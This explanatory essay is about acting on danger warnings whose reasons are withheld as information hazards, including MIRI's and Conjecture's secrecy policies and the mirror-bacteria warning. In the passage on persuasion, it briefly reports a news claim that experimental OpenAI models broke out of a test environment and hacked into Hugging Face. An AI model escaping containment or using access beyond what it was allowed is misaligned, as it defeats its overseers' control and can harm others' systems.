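# Acting together on a danger when the reasons for concern cannot be shared

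## Why explaining a danger can add to it

People who warn of a danger normally give their reasons, and those who have to act can check them. Sometimes the people giving the warning can't explain it, because the explanation may help someone cause the harm or because a law or contract forbids them to speak. Everyone else must then decide whether to believe the warning, what to do about it and how to act together, without seeing the evidence. Nuclear physicists faced this problem in the 1930s, and biologists, computer-security researchers, intelligence services and AI laboratories face versions of it now.

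### Three laboratories and a letter

Suppose a researcher on a small grant finds a way for a handful of competent people to develop, in a few months, a dangerous capability that until now required the budget of a state. Her method relies on a line of work that three laboratories, A, B and C, all pursue to improve their products. As far as she can tell, none of them has noticed that the work could also lead to this capability. She writes to all three and asks them to stop. She doesn't tell them why, because her reasons amount to a set of instructions and each laboratory employs several hundred people.

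The answers she gets are sensible. A's director receives a letter like hers every month or so and wants to know how this one is different. B's director is inclined to believe her, but the line of work covers about forty projects, and he can't tell whether to close all of them or only two, or whether the staff he moves would end up working on something worse. C's director would stop immediately if A and B did, but doesn't intend to stop alone.

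The researcher is the warner, who asks others to act without sharing the evidence behind her warning (the withheld reasons). The directors are the recipients, who must decide without seeing those reasons. An adversary is anyone who would put the reasons to harmful use, whether through malice or carelessness, so a junior engineer at B who tried the route just to see whether it works would count.

### True information that does harm

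In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He excluded false information, which can also do a lot of damage but can at least be corrected, unlike working instructions for causing harm.

Three types of information hazard from Bostrom's catalogue matter here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as a bomb that uses fission, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes, Bostrom added, merely demonstrating that something is possible makes it more likely that someone else will manage it. An attention hazard arises even with publicly available information,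 because an adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm, and anyone who points to the potent ones shortens the search.

The researcher can withhold the data, which is her recipe, but her request still reveals much of the idea that a cheap route exists. It also draws attention to one line of work among the many in the field. Keeping quiet about the reasons therefore lowers the risk without removing it. Clumsy secrecy can raise it again, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the hidden information is valuable.

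How much the bare idea matters depends on who hears it. A digest of writing on information hazards, compiled by Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, includes the argument that the typical criminal or terrorist is not a mastermind and may never think of something that seems obvious to an expert, but could learn it from the expert. The digest also notes that publishing cannot be undone, while keeping a secret leaves the option of publishing later. This favours waiting when the warner is unsure, provided the danger is not urgent.

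None of this makes secrecy the sensible default. Bostrom did not try to measure how common or serious such harms are, and he thought that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard. He also pointed out that policies restricting information have often served special interests, which A's director may reasonably take into account.

### The persuasion paradox

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, came to the problem while working out how worried to be about artificial superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. He found the arguments on both sides weak and began to suspect that they were bound to be weak. His *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) sets out three "persuasion paradoxes" to explain why.

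The most direct way to argue that something could end humanity is to describe in detail how it would happen. Each added step strengthens the argument but also brings it closer to a set of instructions. Nielsen gives the example of an antimatter bomb. Convincing, verifiable directions by which almost anyone could build one cheaply would be a stronger argument than any speculation that a superintelligence might one day find such directions, but they would also put the bomb within almost anyone's reach. A partial argument carries a smaller version of the same risk. Showing that antimatter is a little easier to make than people had thought strengthens the case for concern, but it also helps anyone trying to build the bomb.

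His other two paradoxes describe different obstacles. A strong enough argument that a catastrophe is coming will probably lead people to avert it, so a better argument makes the outcome it predicts less likely. And if people can already describe a pathway to catastrophe in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence, so it is hard to use as evidence about superintelligence in particular.

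Nielsen concluded from the first paradox that people should avoid building the detailed case, and that the vagueness of the usual warnings is "something to celebrate and preserve". He recognized that critics dismiss the argument because it is vague. He mentioned an AI investor who had complained that "the doomers" never describe convincingly how things will go bad, and said he understood the man's frustration.

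Bostrom illustrates the same problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* with a counterfactual about the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Suppose releasing the energy of the atom had been as easy as passing a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass, and Szilard wanted his colleagues to stop publishing. He would persuade few of them without giving his reason, but giving it would spread the knowledge he feared. A government that agreed with him and banned nuclear physics would have much the same problem, since it could not explain the ban to the public in any detail.

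The real Szilard could be more specific. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) points out that he and Einstein gave President Roosevelt details: which materials would fission and why, how a runaway reaction would follow, how German trade policy was relevant, and what American institutions should do. They could probably share this much because knowledge was only part of what a bomb required. A reader of their case would still have needed several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. The paradox is most serious when knowing how is most of the difficulty, as it is with the researcher's cheap route.

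Giving particulars doesn't always make a warning more persuasive. *Ex-Google worker adds to AI alarm* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Bilal Chughtai, a research engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July, wrote that AI has "the potential to kill us all". He cited a public incident in which experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the Hugging Face platform. On the same day Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that the prospect of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science", and President Trump has called such warnings "hoaxes". An incident like the one Chughtai cited is evidence that the early steps of a path to extinction are possible, but Nielsen would rather nobody wrote down the later steps.

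Nielsen's advice is sound for the person giving a warning but doesn't help the person receiving it. Someone hiding a dangerous recipe would be vague, but so would someone who has no recipe, so a recipient who takes silence as a sign of knowledge will also believe any crank who withholds details. Nielsen acknowledges that his paradoxes hold whether the concerns are "well-founded or total baloney".

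Nonlinear's digest suggests a partial workaround: arguing from technologies that don't exist, or arguing more abstractly. Bostrom's glass-and-metal bomb is a good example. It might persuade A's director that humanity is better off without some kinds of knowledge, but he could accept that and still not know whether this particular letter deserves an answer.

The digest also contains a simple way of scoring a public statement about a risk of extinction. In slightly altered notation,

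V = B − H

where B is the gain in the probability of survival because people prepare better, and H is the added probability of catastrophe because bad actors learn something. The researcher's trouble is that the same details drive both terms. If she says almost nothing, B and H both stay near zero. If she sends the recipe, both may be large, and she cannot know in advance which is larger. She needs some way to raise B without raising H along with it.

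### Three grounds for withholding

Dangerous content is only one of the reasons people keep quiet, and a remedy that suits one reason can be useless for another.

When the content is dangerous, the remedy is to control who gets it. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the researchers behind the study and the journal withheld some of the information. They let a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, decide who can see it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the procedure. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The data and code are divided into tiers by potential hazard, with low-risk summaries in the lowest tier.

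A contract can also stop people from explaining a danger. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported growing frustration among DeepMind's London staff at legally binding limits on what they may say. The limits come from a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. According to Actualno's *Google сплашва служителите си, за да не говорят за опасностите*, a Bulgarian summary of the original Washington Post story, many of them signed it as a condition of being hired. One anonymous employee told the Post that the public deserves to know, and that speaking out is often the only way people learn of dangers and potential harms. If what such employees know would help nobody cause harm, tiers and vetting committees are unnecessary, and the remedy is for the employer to waive the clause or for a court or legislature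 to override it. The waiver would have to be explicit, because although there is already doubt whether Google would or could enforce the clause, one employee said that it serves to intimidate people even if it is unenforceable.

The last ground for withholding reasons is that disclosing them would expose a source or a commercial secret. Suppose an official learns from an informant that a manufacturer faked a safety test. Nobody could use that fact to do harm, and no contract binds the official, but only four people attended the meeting where the faking came up, so releasing the minutes would expose the informant. The remedy is to find other evidence for the same conclusion. The official can have an outside laboratory repeat the test and publish the result, which would not identify the informant. If the proof is in a company's designs, publishing it creates what Bostrom calls an intellectual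 property hazard, the risk that a rival firm obtains them. The company might then admit an examiner, a third party who sees the withheld reasons in confidence and reports a judgement on them.

The grounds for withholding reasons can overlap. An employee may be bound by contract and also know something dangerous, in which case a waiver removes only the contractual duty. The grounds are also easy to confuse, sometimes deliberately. A firm that wants to protect a product has a strong incentive to describe its secrets as a public danger. A recipient who can't ask for the reasons can still ask on which ground the warner is withholding them, and the answer usually reveals little.

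### What a solution has to do

Any solution has to perform three tasks, one for each of the replies from A, B and C. It must make the warning credible, so that A's director can distinguish this letter from the others. It must identify the right action, so that B's director knows which projects to close. It must also get the parties to act together, because otherwise C's director will wait indefinitely for the other two.

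Someone who believes a warning about a dangerous capability may decide that the capability is worth having. Szilard and Einstein eventually convinced the top of the American government of the danger from an atomic bomb. As Bostrom recounts, the government then set out, after further nudging from the British, to build the bomb as quickly as possible.

Agreement about the danger doesn't produce joint action either. In September 2026, many researchers at the leading AI companies thought the technology was advancing too fast, and many top executives accepted that it posed risks, according to The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two people at the meeting. But the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to pause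 together, and competitive Chinese models meant that American firms might fall behind. They were in the same position as C's director, and more evidence of the danger alone would not have changed that.

People who have thought about the problem hold roughly five positions. Some would share the reasons only with a small circle of people able to act on them, and ask everyone else to take the circle's word. Others would publish, because they think secrecy does more damage in the long run and that nobody owes deference to a warner who won't publish. A third group would show the reasons in confidence to experts with no stake in the answer, and let those who receive the warning rely on the experts' verdict. A fourth hopes to use zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a statement is true that reveal nothing else. These might establish that a danger exists without revealing how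 to cause it. The fifth group would tell people now what to do and explain later, after an embargo, an agreed period in which informed parties prepare a defence before anyone publishes the details.

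## Keeping the reasons within a small circle

If explaining a danger adds to it, the simplest response is to tell very few people and let them deal with it. The researcher with the cheap route would take her finding to half a dozen colleagues she trusts instead of writing to laboratories A, B and C, and the group would look for a defence before anyone else found the route. A group that can solve a problem by itself avoids the persuasion paradox, because it needs only a few recruits and someone to pay them, and doesn't have to convince the public, or even the three directors, that the problem exists.

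The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, set out to work this way. It studies AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their builders intend. Its staff thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human breadth of ability, would probably cause a catastrophe for all humanity if it arrived before anyone understood alignment. In its *2018 Update*, MIRI announced that most of its research would become "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay internal unless there was an explicit decision to release them. Staff would usually release a result only if they foresaw a specific benefit to safety. The post was published under the name of Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, but several colleagues helped write it.

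### The case for a closed group

Soares thought that people make better decisions about publishing, which is irreversible, if they wait. They have had time to see where an insight leads, and they can choose between telling everyone and telling only other careful groups. He conceded that waiting leaves others less time to build on a result and makes it more likely that somebody will spend months rediscovering it before it comes out.

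The main reason to wait before publishing is that safety research can also make AI systems more capable, and it is hard to tell beforehand when it will. Soares illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic carries a lower and an upper bound through every step of a calculation, so the user knows how large the error can be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so its inventor had no reason to withhold it. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though an engineer can build a program that recognises cats without thinking much about probability. MIRI should spread a theory of alignment as widely as possible if it turns out like interval arithmetic, but publishing one that turns out like probability theory could speed up the development of the systems it was supposed to make safe.

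This argument is weaker if AGI is close. Soares acknowledged that a new theory would then have little time to influence capabilities research, but he didn't want a policy that was safe only in that case. He also gave haste as a reason for secrecy, since writing for outsiders takes time away from research. But haste matters most if AGI is near, which is when a leaked insight would do the least damage.

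Secrecy may also help the people inside the circle to think. MIRI's researchers knew that an idea about alignment might lead to something dangerous five or ten years later, and Soares reported that many of them shied away from ideas they hadn't yet checked for this. Researchers said they thought more freely and had wider-ranging discussions at MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside without a long process. A closed policy lets them discuss an idea with a colleague before they have checked whether it is safe to make public. The evidence is thin, because it consists of what participants said about an arrangement they had chosen. In a reply to Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a forum post linking to the announcement, David Manheim described a similar problem in biosecurity, where people avoid publicly discussing how to prevent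 an attack in case they prompt one.

Soares also doubted that outsiders would lose much. He compared MIRI's unfinished work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, who recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce them to a few equations. But the comparison also supports sharing unfinished work, because Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday and could not have done so if the notes had stayed within a small circle that excluded him.

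A group that expects ever to need secrecy has reason to practise it early, even though most of the material it protects will turn out to be harmless. If the group waits for a dangerous idea before making rules, drafts and messages about the idea will already be in circulation by the time anyone recognises the danger.

### What donors and recruits took on trust

Soares acknowledged that he was conveying what he believed but not necessarily why, and that he didn't expect his account to lead every rational person to the same policy. This put MIRI's supporters in much the same position as A's director, except that MIRI wanted their money or their careers.

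They did receive an outline of the work. MIRI was looking for new foundations for optimization, the process of searching for better solutions. It wanted them to be easier to understand and direct than gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments behind modern machine learning. The work involved building software, much of it in the programming language Haskell. MIRI would not release the technical details "anytime soon". Soares admitted that the progress he saw rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations.

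Recruits had to move to Berkeley to work on the most exciting projects. They could guess whether they would like the secret work by looking at what MIRI had already published, such as logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Soares thought anyone uninterested in that work would probably not like the new research either. A public record like this is a reasonable substitute for reasons because it shows what the group can do, but it becomes outdated if the group stops publishing.

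MIRI expected that it would be harder to attract and assess researchers, raise money and get useful criticism from visitors, and that it would face most of these difficulties in full. Its funding nevertheless held up, though most of it came from two institutions. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), the institute received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other contributors.

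Other researchers expected to lose out. One reader of the announcement, who was planning a dissertation on how to build AI with limited aims, said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had. Donald Hobson worried about bright young people who might join in five years and would prepare by reading MIRI's work. Ben Pace thought closed research was a very bad way to build a field but made sense for a group interested only in making progress itself.

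A group's stated reasons for secrecy are harder to trust because secrecy has many other uses. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what staff could publish around 2022, as they turned their research into products. One anonymous former employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff at OpenAI who combed through papers, mostly for anything that might look bad. MIRI had no product to protect, which is some reason to believe its explanation. But a group that doesn't publish also avoids criticism, even if it doesn't mean to.

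### Conjecture's rules

Conjecture, a start-up founded to work on alignment, published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* in 2022. The policy covers only information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, and expressly excludes information that would merely embarrass the company. It does cover some information that is already public. For example, staff may not reveal that Conjecture uses, or is even interested in using, a published technique for training AI systems faster, because that would draw attention to the technique, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

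The company explained its caution with a short calculation. If each of n people keeps a secret with probability p, and their lapses are independent, the chance that all of them keep it is

P = pⁿ

With 30 people, P is 74% if each is 99% reliable, 21% if each is 95% reliable and 4% if each is 90% reliable. At 95%, a circle of 14 is more likely than not to leak. Real lapses aren't independent, and a secret is harder to keep for ten years than for a month, but the formula shows why Conjecture did not tell its whole staff.

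Every project starts with a conversation between its leader and an "infohazard coordinator", a role Conjecture gave to its head, Connor Leahy. They establish what the project covers, what already exists in writing, who knows about it and who should, and then choose one of three levels.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open it further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list, always including the coordinator | Every project member and the coordinator agree to make it private |
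| Private | Members of listed groups, such as another alignment organisation | Every project member agrees, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approves |
| Public | Anyone | Already open, and nobody can withdraw it |

Anyone can ask for a new project to be secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. An idea that could conceivably advance capabilities starts out secret.

A member who wants to share a secret with someone new first talks to the project leader and then informs everyone on the list. If anyone objects, the coordinator decides. If nobody objects, the coordinator can still veto the newcomer, but should do so only when he knows something about the person that the others don't. Members normally share the information in conversation, because writing leaves traces. They may tell outsiders only what appears on a list of exceptions that all members have approved.

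Anyone who deliberately leaks a secret is dismissed, including executives. The coordinator decides whether a leak was deliberate, and everyone who shares the secret can see how he reached the decision. If Leahy himself is the suspect, the next person in a fixed line of succession takes over and may bring in outsiders. Honest mistakes are treated more leniently so that people report them quickly.

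These rules guard against gossip and carelessness, while Conjecture left spies to other policies. The rules do little to help if the circle is wrong about a danger. A single member can block publication, and so can the trusted outsiders, but no outsider has the power to start a release or to test whether an idea is as dangerous as its discoverer supposed. Leahy knows every secret, settles the disputes and judges the leaks. Publishing the policy lets outsiders hold Conjecture to its procedure, though they can't see the judgements made under it.

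### Keeping a secret one does not believe in

A circle also depends on outsiders who have learned something in confidence. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who later commented on Conjecture's draft, called for a shared policy among alignment researchers, much as nuclear physicists had tried to agree to keep silent between 1939 and 1942. Conjecture argued for common rules on the practical ground that two organisations can talk more openly if each knows what the other will pass on and to whom. It relied on reputation to enforce the rules, which it thought would be enough while the field remained small.

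The hardest case is a listener who thinks the secret is harmless. Suppose the researcher tells a colleague about the cheap route, and he is sure it won't work. Under one proposed norm, he still should not repeat what is dangerous according to someone else's model, even if he rejects that model, unless he also learned it independently of other alignment researchers. A good argument for this norm is that if every confidant follows his own judgement, the least worried of them decides for everyone whether the secret gets out. This is a form of the unilateralist's curse. The researcher would foresee it and tell nobody, and so lose the people who might have found a mistake in her reasoning.

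Taken literally, though, the norm lets anyone who worries about a subject stop others from discussing it. If Alice describes her work freely and Bob, who has nothing to do with it, considers it dangerous, her listeners would have to keep quiet because of Bob, and some people find danger in almost everything. A narrower rule keeps most of the benefit. Listeners honour the conditions Alice set when she told them, whatever they think of her reasons, so she can still confide in a sceptic. They treat Bob's concern as evidence to weigh, but it doesn't oblige them to keep quiet.

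People who hold a secret also meet outsiders who are getting close to it. Conjecture's staff guidance gives the example of an employee who hears someone at a conference speaking publicly about an idea very similar to a secret project. The employee may raise the risk with the speaker only if confident of doing so without revealing anything, and should otherwise consult the project leader and the coordinator. This is a smaller version of the problem the researcher faced in writing to the three laboratories, and the guidance leaves the employee to work out what to say.

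### What happened at MIRI

MIRI had already become secretive before it announced the policy. Jessica Taylor, who has also written against appeals to secret reasons, was a researcher there from 2015 to 2017. Taylor (2021), in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, recalled learning almost nothing about her colleagues' secret projects. Researchers were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to admit it existed. Instead, they were to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

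This fits badly with the claim that secrecy frees people to think. The closed retreats helped because everyone in the room could speak. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* describes the ideal as a central organisation "open on the inside, closed to the outside", and says that MIRI fell short of it. That ideal is hard to reach because, by Conjecture's arithmetic, each additional person who hears a secret makes a leak more likely. A careful group therefore divides into smaller and smaller cells and loses some of the conversation that secrecy was meant to protect.

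People familiar with classified government work did not find the rule strange. In that work, even colleagues with clearance learn only what they need to know, and some projects are so secret that nobody may admit they exist. Critics answered that MIRI's rule hid only who had a secret, and that knowing this would have told a rival almost nothing about AI. Conjecture later chose the milder version, which lets employees say that they are working on something secret but nothing more.

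Taylor also linked this atmosphere to a psychotic breakdown she suffered in October 2017. She said that people had discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive because they thought discussing it would bring it closer, and that after a year of taking such dangers seriously she came to believe her own thoughts could destroy the world. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and writer, disputed the connection. He blamed a social circle she belonged to that was hostile to MIRI, but admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all of his claims. Taylor replied in *Occupational Infohazards*. Forum posts can't establish what caused her breakdown. It is less controversial that secrecy is a strain. Conjecture's own guidance warns that it can be emotionally draining, and suggests giving a secret project a support person who knows only its outline.

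In December 2020 Soares wrote that the undisclosed work he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, still had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Some staff left. Soares couldn't say whether the work had failed because of how MIRI carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and he did not mention secrecy as a cause.

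In 2018, MIRI predicted that the policy would speed up its research considerably. Two years later it gave up on the work, partly because progress was too slow. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because most attempts to rebuild a field from its foundations fail, and no similar group was doing the same work in the open for comparison. An outside critic might have found a flaw in the theory early on, or might have taken up months in argument. Since MIRI didn't publish the work, outsiders can't tell which of Soares's three explanations is right. They also can't tell whether secrecy prevented any harm, because they can't observe what a leak would have done, and the failed ideas may have contained nothing dangerous.

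*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023) gives a more detailed account of a later team. From September 2022, Kwa worked in a group that began with three people and spent one week in six talking with Soares for about four hours a day. The group largely kept Soares's ideas to themselves because they feared that his way of thinking would help with capabilities as well as alignment, and that it would eventually reach OpenAI if they discussed it with other alignment researchers.

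When a reader called this an extraordinary thing to believe, Kwa offered some very rough numbers. He multiplied the chance that the ideas were useful for capabilities by the chance that they would spread if they were. He put the first at 15%, and the second at 15% if the team was careful or 50% if it talked to many people without publishing. The risk was about 2% with care and 7.5% without, so discretion lowered it by about five percentage points. He had earlier put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which gave risks of about 7% and 22.5%, so discretion had seemed to lower the risk by almost sixteen points. Kwa concluded that the team hadn't had enough evidence for its fears and "should have shared more".

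Soares replied that he had only thought it possible that some of his ideas could speed up capabilities if he worked at it, and that he wasn't confident in any of them. He also said that his agreement on sharing was with Vivek Hebbar, one of the original three, and that what the others kept private was a matter for Hebbar's judgement, not his. He suspected that nobody had made this clear to the rest of the team. Kwa had at first described silence about Soares's ideas as a condition of working with him, but then corrected this to say that Soares had demanded it only in a couple of cases. The team had thus kept more secret than Soares had asked. People who are unsure what they may share will usually say nothing, and nobody outside can tell them that the silence is unnecessary.

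MIRI shifted its priorities during 2023, and in 2024 it explained that policy and public communication would probably come before research. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and after the release of ChatGPT they found politicians and the public more willing to listen than they had expected. MIRI did not describe the change as a verdict on secrecy. Its new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, which would require persuading governments.

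## Publishing the reasons, or expecting no deference

MIRI's donors took its reasons on trust, and when the research failed they couldn't tell whether the secrecy had done any good. Some people think nobody should accept such terms. In their view, warners may keep their reasons to themselves, but then they aren't entitled to be believed. A's director would file the researcher's letter with the others he receives, and she couldn't fairly complain, because a crank could have written the same letter.

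### A claim that nobody can check

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made a similar argument in 2019. She had told a colleague about an AI organisation, which she didn't name, that claimed AGI would probably arrive within 20 years. It also said that many of its reasons for thinking so were secret because they would help other people build AGI sooner. The colleague called this a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it, and Taylor thought he had immediately found the most likely explanation. At least one reader guessed that she meant MIRI, which had announced its nondisclosure policy the year before.

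Her essay covers a lot of ground, but the core of the argument has five steps:

1. An organisation working on AGI gets more money and standing if people believe AGI is near.
2. It is therefore likely to claim that AGI is near whether or not it has good evidence.
3. Outsiders can't inspect secret evidence, so they can't catch a mistake or an exaggeration.
4. Experts who could catch it risk their own standing if they speak up.
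5. The claim therefore tells outsiders very little about when AGI will arrive.

Taylor supported the point about money with two historical examples. In 2009 Henry Markram predicted that his Human Brain Project would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union gave the project €1.3 billion, though by 2013 many people already considered it a failure. In 1982 Japan began the Fifth Generation project to take the lead in computing through AI. American companies formed a consortium in response, and the Defense Department started its own large programme. The Japanese project fell well short of its goals, and some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues may have overstated the threat to get money from Washington. Taylor heard similar arguments in conversations about AI risk, where people told her that they had to build AGI before less careful rivals did and that they had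 to discuss strategy in private.

Markram had publicly named a goal and a date, so people could see that he missed them. An organisation that keeps its reasons secret and gives itself 20 years runs much less risk of embarrassment. Critics can't find the weak step in an argument they haven't seen. They may also feel unable to publish their own arguments, because the same reason for secrecy would apply to a rebuttal. For example, a respected person in AI safety discouraged Taylor from writing publicly about the technical arguments.

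All of this can happen without anyone lying. Taylor thought most of the distortion came from people deceiving themselves, and secrecy hides honest mistakes as well as fraud.

Taylor's evidence that the field punishes critics is more mixed. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the AI techniques of the day could not reach human-level intelligence, he found that his colleagues at MIT were afraid to be seen eating with him. In 2018, when Gary Marcus criticised deep learning, several researchers asked what he proposed instead or complained that he wrote for magazines rather than scientific conferences. Taylor objected that Marcus could be right about the limits of a method without having a better one. But one of the researchers she quoted, Zachary Lipton, replied that she had taken him slightly out of context, and that he was considerably more sceptical than Marcus about AGI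 arriving soon. He could correct her because she had published her evidence, and she thanked him and added a note to the essay.

### Biased people can be right

Scott Alexander, who later disputed Taylor's account of her breakdown, thought it unfair to use words like "lie" and "scam" for honest reports of biased reasoning. He also argued that anyone can find a motive behind almost any belief, and that Taylor could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias towards distant dates for AGI. Another participant described what that essay might contain: most AI researchers put AGI far in the future, and many had lived through "AI winters", when funding collapsed after inflated promises, and feared that more hype would cause another.

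Taylor replied that she could not have made an equally good case for the other side, and that courts don't stop hearing cases just because a lawyer can argue for anything. Alexander pointed out that many people predicting early AGI worked for non-profits or universities, not for companies with a product to sell. One of Taylor's supporters answered that non-profits and universities sell advice, which is worth more when a new technology looks dangerous. Nobody in the discussion had measured these pressures. Alexander suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would have been a better test than trading examples.

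Even if Taylor was right about the incentives, they affect only how much people should trust the organisation's word. Someone who ignores a biased warner should go back to what he believed before the warning, not conclude that the danger is unreal. Taylor accepted this. She wasn't certain that AGI was more than 20 years away, and she thought it possible, though unlikely, that some researchers had private evidence that it was close.

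Bolder sceptics have been less accurate. One participant returned to the discussion six years later and admitted to having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact. The people promoting AI in 2019, whatever their motives, had been broadly right that others underrated it. However, this participant was reacting to economic effects that anyone could see, not to secret reasons that had come out. The episode is a reason not to dismiss a conclusion because of who holds it, but it doesn't show that the secret reasons were good.

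A harder objection for Taylor is that open debate favours people who have no dangerous information to withhold. Suppose Alice knows of an easy way to make a biological weapon and therefore avoids the subject in public. Someone else then publishes an essay arguing that such weapons are very hard to make and that defences against them waste money. Alice could refute it by listing the steps, but she would rather let people believe something false than publish them. Readers see no rebuttal and move towards the wrong view. The participant who gave this example conceded that a community can't let anyone take control of its beliefs by declaring subjects off limits, but thought it equally wrong to pretend that open discussion has no downsides.

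Someone who agrees with Taylor can accept all of this and still decline to defer to Alice, because Alice's readers can't tell her silence from that of a person with no answer. Under this policy, recipients will ignore some true warnings, including the ones whose reasons are too dangerous to publish. That is a serious drawback if such warnings are common and a minor one if most people who claim secret reasons are mistaken. But the policy gives warners a strong motive to look for something they can safely disclose. One participant suggested publishing the forecast, along with the share of it that rests on hidden reasons.

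### A decision that rested on a hidden belief

Taylor was writing about outsiders. Later that year, in the online question-and-answer session *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), Ben Pace raised a related worry about people inside the AI risk community. The Center ran workshops on reasoning and recruited people for alignment research. Someone had asked whether the leaders of the Center and MIRI privately expected AGI very soon.

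Many people in the community based their other decisions on when they expected AGI to arrive. Pace quoted one member, Qiaochu, who thought that if AGI were close enough, saving for retirement would be pointless and having children might be irresponsible. Yet well-informed people often advised against sharing information about timelines, and Pace suspected that many members believed AGI was close mainly because their leaders looked frightened.

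Pace compared them to a herd running from a jaguar that most of the animals haven't seen. Following others is often sensible. When a British train is cancelled, only a few passengers can see the board that shows the new platform, and the other fifty do well to follow them. But Pace had sometimes been the first person off a train at an unfamiliar station, guessed which way the exit was, and found everyone following him. A crowd of fifty may be relying on what one person saw, or on a guess. Members who can't ask their leaders for reasons can't find out how many people looked for themselves, so they may treat repetition as independent confirmation.

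When people can't get reasons, rumours about who persuaded whom take their place. In one example from the session, Pace had heard, and half believed for about two years, that a single researcher had alarmed MIRI's staff at a conference. Another participant said it was "not even remotely reasonable" to claim that MIRI took its timelines from that person.

Pace thought some secrets were crucial. He credited MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, with trying harder than almost anyone to explain his thinking about timelines. MIRI had said publicly that its research staff now thought AGI before 2035 was moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. But the person who had asked the question replied that the public statements did not match what he or she had heard privately. Pace doubted that the people keeping quiet had thought enough about the harm secrecy does, though he added, "Of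 course I can't really tell, given the secrecy."

Elsewhere in *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*, he explained why he had recommended donating to MIRI without understanding its technical research. He had read much of the philosophy that led MIRI to the problem and found it coherent. He also thought it healthy that MIRI had alternated between periods of concentrated private work and explanation. He asked for less than Taylor did, since he would trust people for a while if they had explained themselves before and could be expected to do so again.

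### The warning about mirror life

Biologists have published their reasons for concern about mirror bacteria, a danger that could be at least as serious. Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), natural amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, are almost all left-handed, while sugars are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be an ordinary bacterium with every such molecule reversed. Evolution can't produce one, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all these molecules at once, but a laboratory might eventually build one.

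Immune systems detect bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or destroy mirror bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of the natural ones. Bacteria regularly enter the body through tiny breaks in the skin, gut and lungs. A healthy immune system normally clears them, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying. They could also spread through soil and water, because the viruses that kill natural bacteria couldn't infect them and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to consume them.

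Adamala, Agashe and colleagues published this warning in *Science* in December 2024, as *Confronting risks of mirror life*. The 38 authors had first worked through the question among themselves. They included specialists in immunology, ecology, plant biology and biosecurity, as well as researchers who had long hoped to create mirror bacteria. Most were sceptical at first that the danger was serious. The article and a 300-page technical report came out on the same day, along with accounts for general readers. In one of these, *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse concluded that although the risks were uncertain, it was best not to find out.

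Scientists had discussed the risks of mirror bacteria informally for decades, and a reader of *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks*, a forum post announcing the report, noticed that the economist Robin Hanson had raised the subject 14 years earlier. Silence could therefore no longer keep the idea secret, though it might have kept attention away from it. The report added a detailed assessment of whether anyone could build mirror bacteria and what would happen if they escaped.

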